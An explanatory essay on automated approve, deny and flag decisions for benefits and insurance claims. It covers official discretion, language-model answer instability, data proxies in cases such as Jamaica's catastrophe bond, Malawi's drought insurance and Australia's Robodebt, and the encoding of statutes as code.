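# Automated approve, deny and flag decisions on claims and benefits

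## Verdicts, rules and discretion: the basic ideas

In an automated claims decision, software takes an application for money, treatment or a service and returns one of three verdicts: approve it, deny it, or flag it for a person. Tax offices, social security agencies and health insurers use such software because they handle a great many applications, most of them alike. Some programs only do arithmetic with dates and incomes, while others estimate how likely a claim is to be fraudulent or read a doctor's letter. All of them raise the question of how much of a decision a legislature or an insurer can settle in advance and how much it must leave to whoever handles the case. Lawyers and students of government argued about this long before computers.

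### A claim from birth certificate to appeal

Dutch child benefit is an ordinary claim, and *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes how it is processed. Parents register a birth with their municipality, and the municipal register sends the child's details to the Social Insurance Bank, the agency that pays the benefit. The Bank's software prepares an application, which the parents check. In a standard case they need do nothing more. The software then compares the record with the legal conditions, such as the child being under 18, and issues a decision. In 2014, when the scheme had just under 2 million claimants, computers decided 77 percent of cases and civil servants decided the rest. The result also goes to a second agency, whose computers use it to start processing a means-tested supplement. Parents who disagree can object to the Bank and then go to an administrative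 court, where, as *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) explains, they don't need a lawyer.

Most decisions on benefits and insurance claims go through the same stages: evidence, a rule or score applied to it, a verdict, human review of some cases, a notice, and an appeal. Offices can shorten or skip a stage. When a Dutch child turns 6 or 12, the benefit amount changes, but the parents get no written decision unless they ask for one. Agencies also shorten the evidence stage when they receive data from another office, which they usually accept without checking its substance, relying on citizens to report mistakes.

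Offices flag files for two different reasons. Sometimes the software cannot decide a case, either because the database lacks the details, as when a child was born abroad, or because the agency found it too expensive to turn the relevant law into code. At other times the file matches a pattern that the agency associates with fraud. The Dutch tax administration, for example, settles about 90 percent of 11 million returns a year by computer and uses a fixed set of fraud-risk rules to pick out the rest for an official. Whoever receives a flagged file needs to know why it was flagged, because a missing birth certificate calls for a letter to a registry, while a suspicion of fraud calls for an investigation. An office that confuses the two will investigate people who have done nothing suspicious, such as parents whose child was born abroad.

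Flagging is also a decision. Zouridis and colleagues point out that staff in these agencies handle only the cases that the software has put aside. Staff see a mistake in any other case only if the claimant notices it and objects.

### Which programs give the same answer twice

The oldest kind of program, the rule engine, applies conditions that people wrote down beforehand. Sweden's checks each condition for parental benefit in turn against a defined set of evidence, then issues both the decision and the notice. According to *Rule-based versus AI-driven benefits allocation*, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency settles 65 to 71 percent of cases this way with no official involved. Rule engines are designed to give the same verdict whenever the data and the program version are the same, but they can still be hard to follow. The Dutch systems have been added to for so many years that Zouridis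 and colleagues found their decision rules virtually untraceable, even for IT experts.

A statistical score comes from a model that has found patterns in past cases. The model might estimate the chance that a claim is fraudulent at 0.83, and the agency then needs a cut-off above which a person looks at the file. The same file should get the same score as long as nobody changes the model. But if the agency retrains the model on newer cases, a claimant's score can change even when the law and the claimant's circumstances have not.

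Language models write text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or word fragment, and they can give different answers to the same question. This can happen even when operators set a model's "temperature" to zero, which is meant to make it always choose the most likely fragment. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested this in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, using 500 questions based on US appeals cases in which the judges had disagreed. They asked each question 20 times. Claude 3.5 named different winners on different runs for 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o for 43 percent and Gemini 1.5 for 50.4 percent. A legal expert who compared contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in them; the models had weighed the same arguments differently. The questions were deliberately hard and all three models are long out of date, so these percentages don't describe current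 models, but the problem persists. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two runs of one model listed the legal issues in the same 50 judgments and scored 78.3 percent on F1, a measure of overlap that reaches 100 when two lists match exactly, compared with 88.1 percent for two human experts.

Engineers know at least one major cause of different answers to identical requests, and they can fix it. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition affects the last digits. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the order of addition depends on the batch size, which varies with traffic. The resulting tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the texts then differ from that point on. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes 1,000 identical requests, at temperature zero, for an account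 of the physicist Richard Feynman. They produced 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 words or word fragments, and then 992 placed his birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". Once the engineers had made the order of addition independent of the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The fix slowed the system down. In a separate test, the improved version took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports the same property for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models.

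An insurer or agency that pays for the right set-up can therefore have a language model that gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input. A rule engine still offers more. A condition is checkable when anyone who applies the stated test to the same permitted evidence gets the same answer and can run the test again later. If the test is to ask a particular model, it can be run again, but a claimant or a judge cannot work through it independently, and rewording the facts may change the answer.

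Many offices combine these programs. The Dutch tax administration uses a calculation together with fraud-risk rules, and has announced that data analysis will replace the rules. A language model can pull dates and diagnoses out of a letter for a rule engine to test. The verdict is then only as repeatable as the model's reading of the letter. These combinations also differ in how much they leave to a person. Putri and Syahrina use a four-step scale in *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*: the software prepares information for an official, suggests a verdict that an official must approve, carries out a verdict unless an official steps in, or decides alone.

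### Rules, standards and the senses of discretion

A rule engine needs rules, and a good deal of law consists of something else. A rule is a norm that fixes its conditions before the case arises, such as "income below 1,500 a month". A standard, such as "reasonable" or "medically necessary", gets its content only when someone applies it. (Rules can have vague edges as well, since somebody has to say what counts as income.)

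Legislatures can often govern the same subject by fixed rules or by discretion. Until 1990, a Dutch police officer who stopped a speeding driver could settle for a warning, and the prosecutor and the judge could each consider the circumstances afresh. Since then, a driver who exceeds the limit by, for example, 15 kilometres an hour has owed a fixed fine whatever the circumstances. Bovens and Zouridis observe that if/then laws like this translate easily into decision trees, while laws that only list the interests an official must weigh do not. Schneider (1992), in *Discretion and Rules*, writes that broad rules in law generally are bound to be incomplete and sometimes unfair, and that giving discretion to the people who apply them repairs some of that but reduces the advantages of having rules and creates a risk of abuse.

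In the strict sense, "discretion" means room to choose between outcomes that the governing norm permits. Officials at the old Dutch student grants office had this discretion because the ministry regarded a scholarship as more of a favour than a right and felt free to decide who got one and how much. Dworkin (1967), in *The Model of Rules*, called this strong discretion. His example is a sergeant ordered to pick any five men for a patrol. Others may criticise the choice as careless or spiteful, but no choice of five men would breach the order, because it sets no standard for choosing them.

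A sergeant ordered to take the five most experienced men has discretion only in what Dworkin called a weak sense, because the order sets a test and applying it takes judgement. Grants officials used this kind of judgement when they decided whether a student's parents counted as "unwilling to pay", or estimated the income of shopkeepers who kept no proper accounts. Dworkin's second weak sense covers decisions that no higher official may reverse, such as a baseball umpire's call at second base. He drew these distinctions to argue that judges who run out of clear rules still have a duty to find the right answer, rather than a free choice. If the argument holds for insurers too, a decision about medical necessity can be wrong even when the contract does not define the term.

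Officials also have a freedom that no statute grants them. The American political scientist Michael Lipsky (1969), in *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy*, defined street-level bureaucrats as public employees, such as police officers, teachers and lower-court judges, who deal with citizens constantly, work fairly independently and can affect those citizens' lives a good deal. They have too little time and information for each case, so they develop routines. Judges with crowded dockets, for example, set bail without knowing the defendant's background. Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, argued that these routines add up to the policy that citizens actually get, whatever the legislature intended. Writing more rules does not reliably limit this freedom. Welfare regulations were so encyclopedic, and changed so often, that nobody could expect staff to follow more than the basic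 ones, and with so many rules, staff could choose which to invoke.

Lipsky doubted that governments could program this freedom away. He thought that some situations are too complicated for instructions, and that in others the public wants compassion as well as impartiality. He wrote that "we are not prepared as a society to abandon decisions about people" to machines.

### From street level to system level

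Twenty-two years later, Bovens and Zouridis described two Dutch agencies that had largely done so. At the student grants office, officials had once known most of the applicants. They gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that the student could pay for his own education. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. But automating one step forced the office to standardise the step before it, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept what the computer proposed. In 1986 a new law spelled out the assessment in detail. Clerks now typed in forms, the computer decided, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected.

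Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. As applicants began to enter their own data and the agency drew the rest from other registers, the clerks started to disappear as well. Bovens and Zouridis call the result a system-level bureaucracy, in which the staff consists of designers, managers, a help desk and lawyers who handle complaints and objections. The handling of traffic fines changed in the same way, but faster. Cameras replaced patrol cars, and a collection agency now sends out fines without human intervention.

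The legislature took back the discretion to decide who deserved a grant, and officials lost most of their freedom in practice. Someone still had to judge what the law's vague terms meant, but now a designer or a lawyer on the design team did this once, for all applicants. They could get it wrong, as when the administrative court rejected the student grants system's interpretation of the travel-expense scheme.

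Bovens and Zouridis welcomed the end of personal favouritism but worried about rigidity. For example, a driver who could prove that a traffic sign had been missing used to have a chance of a lower fine, but the new law removed that chance. They proposed hardship clauses, parliamentary oversight of the software, and public access to the decision trees. They also cite Groothuis and Svensson's finding that most errors occurred where the software supported only part of a decision and officials relied on it too heavily, which casts doubt on partial automation as a safe middle course.

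Bovens and Zouridis draw on only two agencies in one country, and they confine their claim to "decision-making factories" that process thousands of cases under a legal framework. Lipsky's teachers and police officers mostly fall outside it. Even in these factories, officials keep some discretion. Zouridis and colleagues cite research by Jorna and Wagenaar in which officials kept their freedom of interpretation but the system concealed it. They also say that staff in complex areas can still influence an outcome through the data they enter, and that data analysts, who look for the patterns that mark a case as risky, are a new group with wide discretion. Putri and Syahrina reviewed 21 empirical studies from 2020 to 2025 and found the greatest loss of discretion in labour market services and the least in policing, though only one study covered policing and only one covered the courts.

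### Noise, bias and the two errors

An office makes a wrongful approval when it grants a claim that should fail, and a wrongful denial when it refuses one that should succeed. Either error may come from noise, which is unwanted variation between decisions on the same facts, or from bias, which is error in one direction.

Suppose a benefit goes to people with an income below 1,500 a month, and a shopkeeper without proper accounts has a true income of 1,480. Two offices each ask five officials to estimate it.

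| | Five estimates | Average | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 1,380; 1,430; 1,480; 1,530; 1,580 | 1,480 | 3 approve, 2 deny |
| Office B | 1,530 from all five | 1,530 | 5 deny |

Office A's estimates are noisy but unbiased. They have a standard deviation of about 71, and their average is right. Office B's estimates have no noise but a bias of 50, so every one is too high by that amount. The shopkeeper qualifies, but every official in Office B wrongly denies the claim, while in Office A the outcome depends on which official handles it. Suppose a second shopkeeper has a true income of 1,520, which does not qualify, and the officials make the same errors. Office A's estimates run from 1,420 to 1,620, and two of its five officials wrongly approve the claim. Office B's officials all estimate 1,570 and correctly deny it. Office A's noise therefore produces both wrongful denials and wrongful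 approvals, while Office B's upward bias produces only wrongful denials.

Statisticians combine the two in the mean squared error, which is the square of the bias plus the square of the standard deviation. It is 5,000 for Office A and 2,500 for Office B, so Office B is better by this measure, although it turns away every eligible claimant with an income of 1,450 or more. A repeatable program with a mistake in it works like Office B. Running it again or comparing its verdicts on identical files will never expose the mistake, because the verdicts will always be the same. To find the mistake, somebody has to check what the shopkeeper really earned.

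## How a person's circumstances become checkable facts

The office judges a shopkeeper's income from a number in a record, not by watching the till. Somebody had to choose that record, find the right line in it and assume that the line covers the right weeks. If they made a mistake in any of these steps, the rule engine still processes the number as if it were correct.

### From a legal condition to a value

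Suppose Ana Silva claims a benefit for people who earned less than 1,500 in March. The legislature wrote that condition, and a designer at the agency picks a data field to represent it, such as gross pay in March, and a source for the field, such as the payroll returns that employers send to the tax office. Software then matches Ana's claim to an entry in those returns and copies a value, say 1,380, for the rule engine to compare with 1,500.

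This process can go wrong even when every calculation is correct. The law may count money earned in March while the field records money paid in March, so Ana loses her claim because her February wages arrived late. Her employer may report only once a year. Cash jobs don't appear in any return. If an agency treats a missing record as zero income, it will approve people who earn too much to qualify, but if it treats a missing payslip as a sign of concealment, it will refuse people who are eligible. The match fails when two women named Ana Silva share a birthday, or when one employer trades under two names and the software counts the same wages twice.

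Officials can still check the condition, but only against the record. If ten of them look up the entry, they will all read 1,380, even if it belongs to another person named Ana Silva.

Designers often choose a field because they can fill it, and the field then serves as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the fact the law is concerned with. Some anti-poverty schemes use a proxy means test, which estimates a family's income from its roof and floor. *The Automated Welfare State* (2023) describes how Australia changed its invalid pension in this way. Applicants once had to show that they personally had an 85 percent incapacity for work. From the 1990s they needed a minimum score on tables of functional impairment, and the question became whether people with that class of impairment could do any job anywhere in the country. The new test and related changes significantly reduced the number of people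 who qualified.

A proxy can be much cruder than a table of impairments. When the US government required states to verify home carers' hours electronically, Arkansas adopted an app with optional location tracking. The app recorded a breach when carers left the property on an errand or to go out with the person they looked after. It measured presence at an address, which is only part of a carer's job.

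Whether a proxy causes injustice depends a good deal on its legal status. A contract or statute can make the proxy the condition, so everyone knows in advance what counts. If an agency instead uses the proxy as evidence of another fact, it may get that fact wrong.

### Jamaica's catastrophe bond

Parametric insurance pays according to a measured proxy for the damage, such as rainfall or wind speed, whereas an ordinary insurer sends someone to assess the damage itself. The policy pays when the measurement crosses a trigger, a level that both sides agreed beforehand, and a payout schedule converts the measurement into money. The policyholder does not have to prove a loss and usually gets the money quickly, but accepts basis risk, which is the chance that the measurement does not match the loss. For example, a flood may ruin a town without triggering a payout because the rain gauge stayed below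 the agreed level, or the policy may pay out after heavy rain that did no damage.

Jamaica bought hurricane cover of this kind in 2024 through a catastrophe bond issued by the World Bank. Investors put up US$150 million. If a severe enough storm hits, Jamaica gets some or all of that money. Otherwise, investors get it back with a high return. Ahmed and Rambarran (2024), in *World Bank Should Course-Correct for More Flexible CAT Bond Trigger Conditions*, put that return at seven percent above the US Treasury rate, and Jamaica's cost at US$10.5 million a year.

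The contract divides the island and the sea around it into 19 boxes. Each box has its own threshold for central pressure, the air pressure in the middle of the storm, which falls as a hurricane strengthens. Jamaica receives money if the storm's track crosses a box while the pressure is at or below its threshold. The smallest payout is 30 percent of the bond, or US$45 million, and the amount rises linearly to 100 percent as the pressure drops. Suppose, for illustration, that payouts for a box start at 950 millibars and reach 100 percent at 920. A storm at 951 would release nothing, and one at 935, halfway between 950 and 920, would release 30 + 70 × 0.5 = 65 percent, or US$97.5 million.

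Jamaica's catastrophe bond uses only a storm's position and pressure. The data come from the US National Hurricane Center, and an outside firm called the calculation agent compares the storm's track with the bond's geographic boxes. The trade news site Artemis reported in *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe* that the bond uses the centre's running track file. Some older bonds used a reanalysed track, which could take weeks to appear and sometimes differed from the first version. Jamaica and its investors gave up some accuracy to get a quick and final answer.

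Hurricane Beryl passed just south of Jamaica in early July 2024. Near its closest approach, its central pressure was 959 millibars and rising. Artemis placed the track in two of the bond's boxes, with payout thresholds of 950 and 940 millibars. Plenum Investments, which held part of the bond, counted six boxes and found the pressure too high in all of them, according to Insurance Journal (2024). The bond paid nothing, although officials had declared the whole island a disaster area.

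Experts disagree about how close Hurricane Beryl came to triggering the bond. Robert Muir-Wood of Moody's told Fortune, for *Hurricane Beryl didn't trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024), that the pressure was one or two millibars too high in one or two zones. Meenan estimates in *Hurricane Beryl* that Jamaica would have received at least US$45 million if the pressure had been 10 millibars lower or the track 15 kilometres further north. The early readings fit Meenan's estimate better, since 959 millibars is nine above the threshold of 950. They also suggest why 15 kilometres mattered, because a storm at 959 would have met the next box's threshold of 960.

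Ahmed and Rambarran, writing for a group of climate-vulnerable countries, argued that the bond's trigger was so rigid that it protected investors and left Jamaica exposed. They wanted the World Bank to combine hard measurements with softer conditions, such as a declared state of emergency, as one of the bank's own credit lines already does. But a government that declares an emergency to draw on a credit line has to repay the money. If a declaration could trigger the bond's payout, Jamaica's ministers would be deciding whether investors lost their money, and investors would presumably charge for that. George Richardson of the World Bank told Fortune that bonds that pay out more often cost more in premiums. His colleague Michael Bennett said the parameter is the central term of the bond, not fine print.

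Meenan, a risk finance specialist at the Centre for Disaster Protection in London, denies that Beryl was a case of basis risk, because Jamaica had bought the bond to cover rarer and worse storms. The bond's modelled chance of paying was 2.34 percent a year, or about once in 42 years. Beryl did about US$200 million of damage, or 1.1 percent of GDP. Relative to the economy, that made it roughly the fifth most costly storm in 25 years, so storms like it happen about once every five years. Meenan concedes that 25 years is too short a record for a precise estimate, but the gap between five and 42 years is large enough to support the argument. Jamaica had arranged other money for such storms, including US$26.9 million from a Caribbean insurance pool and a US$207 million credit line that it apparently did not need to use.

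The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Tropical Cyclone Update* (2025) recorded that the storm made landfall near New Hope on 28 October 2025 with an estimated central pressure of 892 millibars. The calculation agent, AIR Worldwide, used only the storm's path and pressure, so nobody had to survey the damage first. Nine days after landfall, it confirmed that Jamaica was due the full US$150 million, according to the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026).

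The trigger worked, but the bond covered less than 2 percent of Jamaica's losses, which were US$8.8 billion according to The Watchers' *Post-season NHC report finds Melissa tied for strongest Atlantic hurricane* (2026). The Caribbean pool added nearly US$92 million, according to the World Bank's *Jamaica preparedness delivers after devastating hurricane* (2025), bringing the share to just under 3 percent. In May 2026 Jamaica took out a new US$200 million bond with a modelled 3.86 percent chance of paying in any year. This is well above the earlier 2.34 percent, though the World Bank's change of modelling firm may explain part of the difference.

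### Malawi and the wrong kind of maize

Insurers have to build a drought index from several estimates because drought has no single reading like a storm's central pressure. African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency whose insurance company covers governments against drought, uses a model called Africa RiskView. The model uses satellite rainfall data to calculate whether a reference crop got enough water, estimates how many people will go short of food, and converts that number into the cost of helping them.

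Malawi paid US$4.7 million for insurance cover for the 2015-16 season. *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a report for ActionAid, a charity that opposes this kind of insurance, gives the terms. Malawi would receive up to US$30 million if the model estimated that more than 1.39 million people were in need, at a response cost above US$58.58 million. The harvest failed, and in May 2016 the government and its partners, including UN agencies, assessed 6.5 million people as needing food aid. The model's estimate was 20,594, so the policy did not pay out. The model placed all of these people in two central districts, although field studies found the south worst affected.

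African Risk Capacity (2016) investigated and traced the error to the model's assumption about which maize farmers grew. The rainfall data matched readings on the ground, but the model assumed maize that takes 120 to 140 days to grow, while household surveys showed that many farmers had switched to a variety that takes 90. A dry spell at the wrong moment harms the faster maize more, because later rain comes too late to help it. After analysts corrected the assumption, the model's count rose from 20,594 to about 2 million, and the insurer issued an amended policy and paid about US$8.1 million.

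Even the corrected count was less than a third of the government's. Reeves says this might be because the model left out rising food prices, the lingering effects of earlier droughts and floods, and the stage of growth at which the rain failed. An interim analysis by African Risk Capacity suggested that the crop error occurred because the team had concentrated on making the model reproduce past droughts and had paid less attention to what farmers were now planting.

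People also disagree about what kind of correction this was. A senior Malawian official told Reeves that the agency had refused to review its decision and that the government then took the case to the agency's board. A newspaper reported the finance minister as saying that the parties had agreed on US$4 million, which sounds like bargaining. African Risk Capacity said the parties had not negotiated, only agreed to change the reference crop, but it confirmed that it had no set procedure for reviewing a payout decision. The new crop assumption was better supported than the old one, so the change was probably right. But people made it after they knew what answer it would give, and they looked for the error because 20,594 was absurd. A less absurd wrong answer, such as 900,000, might well have gone uncorrected.

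The correction also used up the time the insurance was supposed to save. Malawi's plan counted on money in May 2016 and food distribution by August, but the payment arrived in January 2017. Malawi did not renew the policy for the next season. It later bought drought cover again, and ABC News' *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million* reports that this cover paid out after the 2024 drought.

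An earlier Malawian scheme had failed for a simpler reason. It never paid out because it used a national average of drought, and whenever one region was dry, enough rain fell in another to keep the average from crossing the trigger.

### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged people's wages over time and used the result to claim money from them. Under the Social Security Act 1991, a person's benefit depends on what they earned in each fortnight, so that someone without work gets help in the same fortnight. The tax office had only the total that employers reported for a period of employment, and employers did not have to state that period more precisely than the financial year.

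*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a post on the law blog barnoldlaw, reproduces the overview from the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme. According to the overview, the Department of Human Services' software compared the employer's yearly total with what the person had declared and told the person to explain any difference online. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the software divided the yearly total evenly among the fortnights.

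Suppose someone earns A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and earns nothing in the other 13. Their income totals A$13,000, an average of A$500 over the 26 fortnights. Suppose also that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, that the first A$150 of income does not count, and that each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents. The person claims only while out of work and declares everything correctly.

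| In each fortnight without work | On actual income | On averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$500 |
| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | (500 − 150) × 0.5 = A$175 |
| Benefit due | A$600 | A$425 |

The person received A$600 in each of 13 fortnights, so the software calculates an overpayment of A$175 per fortnight and a total debt of A$2,275, none of which the person owes. In many cases the department also charged a 10 percent penalty, which would bring the demand to A$2,502.50.

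The employer's total is accurate in this example, but it doesn't show how much the person earned in each fortnight, which a fortnightly test needs. Averaging the total can produce an error in either direction. If the same person had stayed on the benefit all year, they would correctly have received A$600 in each fortnight without work and A$175 in each working fortnight, or A$10,075 altogether. A calculation based on average earnings would put their entitlement at A$11,050.

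Averaging does no harm to someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but very few claimants did. According to government figures reported by Austaxpolicy, only about 5 percent of people who had earnings while on Newstart, the unemployment payment, had a stable income over a financial year. Among people who had earnings while on youth payments, fewer than 3 percent did. Of those whose income varied, more than 80 percent had periods in which it differed from their average by over A$200 a fortnight. The department could have learned this from data the government already held.

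For years before Robodebt, officials compared tax records with declared incomes and picked out about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to give details. Under Robodebt, a mismatch that had previously only flagged a file for review was treated as proof of overpayment unless the person could show otherwise. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notifications a week, about as many as the files it used to review in a year.

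Other failures added to the problems caused by averaging. The software sometimes treated two versions of an employer's name as separate employers and counted the wages twice. Letters went to old addresses. The department's website had advised people to keep payslips for six months, but officials were now asking about jobs from up to five years earlier. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 percent of people made contact, so the designers had reason to expect most cases to end in averaging. Some people logged on and confirmed the yearly total because it was right, with no warning of how the software would use it. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system. The debt notices did not explain the calculation. By contrast, case officers in a Swedish student welfare programme explained such income discrepancies and gave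 people an immediate chance to correct the data, according to *The Automated Welfare State*.

The debts were unlawful. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) gives three reasons: the department used average income where the Act required actual income, it made people disprove debts that it should have had to prove, and an average is not evidence of what anyone earned in a particular fortnight. The outcome depended on the legal status of the proxy. Jamaica had signed a contract that made central pressure the condition for payment, so it had no claim at 959 millibars, regardless of the damage. Australia's parliament had made actual income the condition, and the department had no power to replace it with an average.

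In late 2014, government lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the Act, but the proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 said no new legislation was needed and did not mention averaging. In December 2016, the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community services, wrote to the minister to explain the averaging error. The government did not announce an end to debts based solely on averaged tax data until 19 November 2019, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Services Australia's Income Compliance Report*.

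The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) calls Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Its 57 recommendations ask the government, among other things, to take legal advice on the whole exchange of data between the tax office and the benefits agency, to document every step of its data matching, and to publish business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. Publication would help, but outsiders had worked out Robodebt's flaw within months, and ministers still carried on for almost three years.

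Carney counts 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, and A$1.751 billion that the government had to repay or write off. A first class action settlement distributed about A$112 million in 2022, and the Federal Court approved a second on 23 June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. The second settlement took the scheme's total cost above A$2.4 billion. About 125,000 people had registered, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026), so the compensation averages about A$3,800 each. They can choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment of the harm they suffered. The administrators expect to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, while payments for individually assessed claims should begin in mid-2028.

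### Work requirements in Medicaid

American states face a similar gap between law and data in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Under a July 2025 federal law, states that extended Medicaid to more low-income adults must introduce a work requirement for them by 1 January 2027, unless the federal government grants extra time. Those aged 19 to 64 must complete 80 hours a month of work, training or community service, or study at least half-time, unless they are exempt.

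States can rarely look up how many hours someone worked. Their wage records, which they keep for unemployment insurance, generally show how much an employer paid someone in a quarter but not how long the person worked. The law therefore also accepts earnings, and a month counts if the person earned at least US$580, which is 80 times the federal minimum wage of US$7.25. But a quarterly total of US$1,740 could mean US$580 in each of three months or all of it in one, and a state that divided the total by three would repeat Robodebt's mistake. For seasonal workers, the law allows an average over six months, so a state that averages their income over that period is applying the legal test.

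Some exemptions from Medicaid's work requirement are easier for a state to check than others. A state knows an enrollee's age, and often knows whether she is pregnant, grew up in its foster care system or already meets the work rules for food aid. Past medical bills may show that someone is too ill to work, but a new applicant has no past bills with Medicaid, and a person who avoids doctors has few. Cash jobs, volunteering and caring for a disabled relative seldom appear in government databases. The law requires states to use reliable data they already have, where possible, before they ask people for documents. If the data don't settle the question, the person gets a notice and has 30 days to respond.

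Arkansas tried a similar requirement in 2018. The state used its own data to excuse some people, and the rest had to report their hours every month, at first only through a website. In the state's records, someone who had worked 80 hours but failed to log on looked the same as someone who had not worked at all. About 18,000 people lost their cover within months, and a federal judge stopped the scheme in March 2019.

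## How written rules become code

Once an agency has a figure for someone's income, it uses a program written from a statute to apply the law to that figure. The program may fail to do what its designers specified, for instance because a programmer typed "greater than" instead of "less than". The specification itself may also misstate the law. Robodebt's software divided yearly wages by the number of fortnights, as its designers intended, but the resulting debts were unlawful. Tests and mathematical proofs can show that a program follows its specification, but somebody has to read the statute to check that the specification matches the law, and readers disagree about what statutes mean.

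Some governments now write the code for their rules themselves and publish it alongside the text. They call this practice rules as code, though the idea is much older than the name. According to *The Legislative Recipe* (2021), New South Wales issued its Community Gaming Regulation 2020, on how charities and businesses may run community games, in human-readable and machine-readable versions.

### The British Nationality Act in Prolog

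In the summer of 1983 a student, Fariba Sadri, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic without expert legal help (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986, *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*). The translation consists of rules that the programming language Prolog can run, each with one conclusion and a list of conditions. For example, a person is a British citizen if they were born in the United Kingdom on or after the day the Act took effect, and a parent was a citizen or settled in the country at the time of the birth. To find out whether someone is a citizen, the program works backwards from the conclusion to the conditions. It looks for a rule that defines each condition, and asks the user when there is none.

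The team had a lot of trouble with definitions and dates. They first treated being someone's parent as a permanent fact. Then they reached a section under which a child born outside marriage becomes legitimate when the parents marry. Under the Act, a man is the father only of his legitimate children, so he could become a father years after the birth. The team therefore had to add a date to every rule that mentioned a parent. Once the program had hundreds of rules, they write, it was largely a matter of luck whether a small change was easy.

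The team handled most exceptions with a shortcut called negation as failure, in which the program treats an exception as not applying unless it can show that it does. This is safe when the program has all the relevant facts, but it fails for abandoned babies. Under the Act, a newborn found abandoned in the country counts as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". When nobody knows who the parents are, the program cannot show that either of them qualifies, so it concludes that neither does and refuses citizenship, which is the opposite of what the Act requires. The team rewrote the condition so that the program refuses only when both parents are known and neither qualifies.

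The programmers also had to fill gaps in the Act. They could not tell from it on what date a foundling becomes a citizen. They reasoned that it should be the date of birth, but nobody knows a foundling's birthday, so they used the date the baby was found. Discretion that the Act granted explicitly was easier to handle. One section lets a minister extend a twelve-month limit to six years in special circumstances, so the programmers wrote a second rule with the added condition that the minister had decided to extend the limit. For a vague term such as "good character", the program gave a conditional answer, such as "Peter is a citizen if he is of good character."

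### General rules and their exceptions

Drafters usually state a general rule first and add the exceptions later, sometimes pages later. Programmers tend to test for special cases first, so they have to rearrange the statute, and a lawyer can no longer compare the code with it line by line. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language that keeps the drafters' order, with the code for each paragraph placed directly under its text. Its main example is an American tax rule under which people who sell a home that they owned and lived in for two of the last five years pay no tax on up to $250,000 of the gain. A later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for some couples, and another denies the exemption to anyone who used it in the previous two years.

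Inside Catala, every value has the form

⟨e₁, …, eₙ | j : c⟩

where c is the result under the general rule, j is the condition for that rule, and e₁ to eₙ are the exceptions. The program evaluates the exceptions first. If exactly one applies, it supplies the result. If none applies and j is true, the result is c, and if j is false there is no result. If two or more exceptions apply, the program stops with a conflict error, because either the programmer forgot to rank them or the law contradicts itself. An exception can have exceptions of its own.

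Suppose a city has this rule for a heating grant: "A tenant with an income below 1,500 a month receives the grant, unless the rent includes heating, unless the tenant lives in temporary accommodation." A programmer could read the last clause as an exception to the one before it. Tenants in temporary accommodation would then get the grant even if their rent includes heating, perhaps because they pay so much for it.

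```
verdict = deny
  exception if income < 1500: verdict = approve
    exception if heating_in_rent: verdict = deny
      exception if temporary_housing: verdict = approve
```

Another programmer could read the two clauses as separate exclusions, perhaps because the city already pays the hostels' heating bills. The code joins them with "or" because two separate exceptions would cause a conflict error if both applied, even though both deny the grant.

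```
verdict = deny
  exception if income < 1500: verdict = approve
    exception if heating_in_rent or temporary_housing: verdict = deny
```

Omar Haddad has an income of 1,200 and lives in a hostel where the rent includes heating. In the first program, his income qualifies him for the grant, the heating clause disqualifies him, and the hostel clause makes him eligible again. In the second program, he does not get the grant.

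| Tenant with an income below 1,500 | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tenancy, pays for heating separately | approve | approve |
| Ordinary tenancy, rent includes heating | deny | deny |
| Temporary accommodation, pays for heating separately | approve | deny |
| Temporary accommodation, rent includes heating | approve | deny |

The programs give the same result for everyone in an ordinary tenancy, so a tester who tries only those cases will find no difference. Each program runs exactly as specified and gives Omar the same decision every time he applies. To choose between them, the city has to decide what its rule means.

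Trained people can encode the same law differently. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, cites an experiment by Witt and colleagues in which legally trained coders encoded the Australian Copyright Act differently unless they had first agreed on the key terms. Bae also cites Coppola's work on the Italian electoral law, where competing readings of the law result in different deputies being elected from the same 2022 votes.

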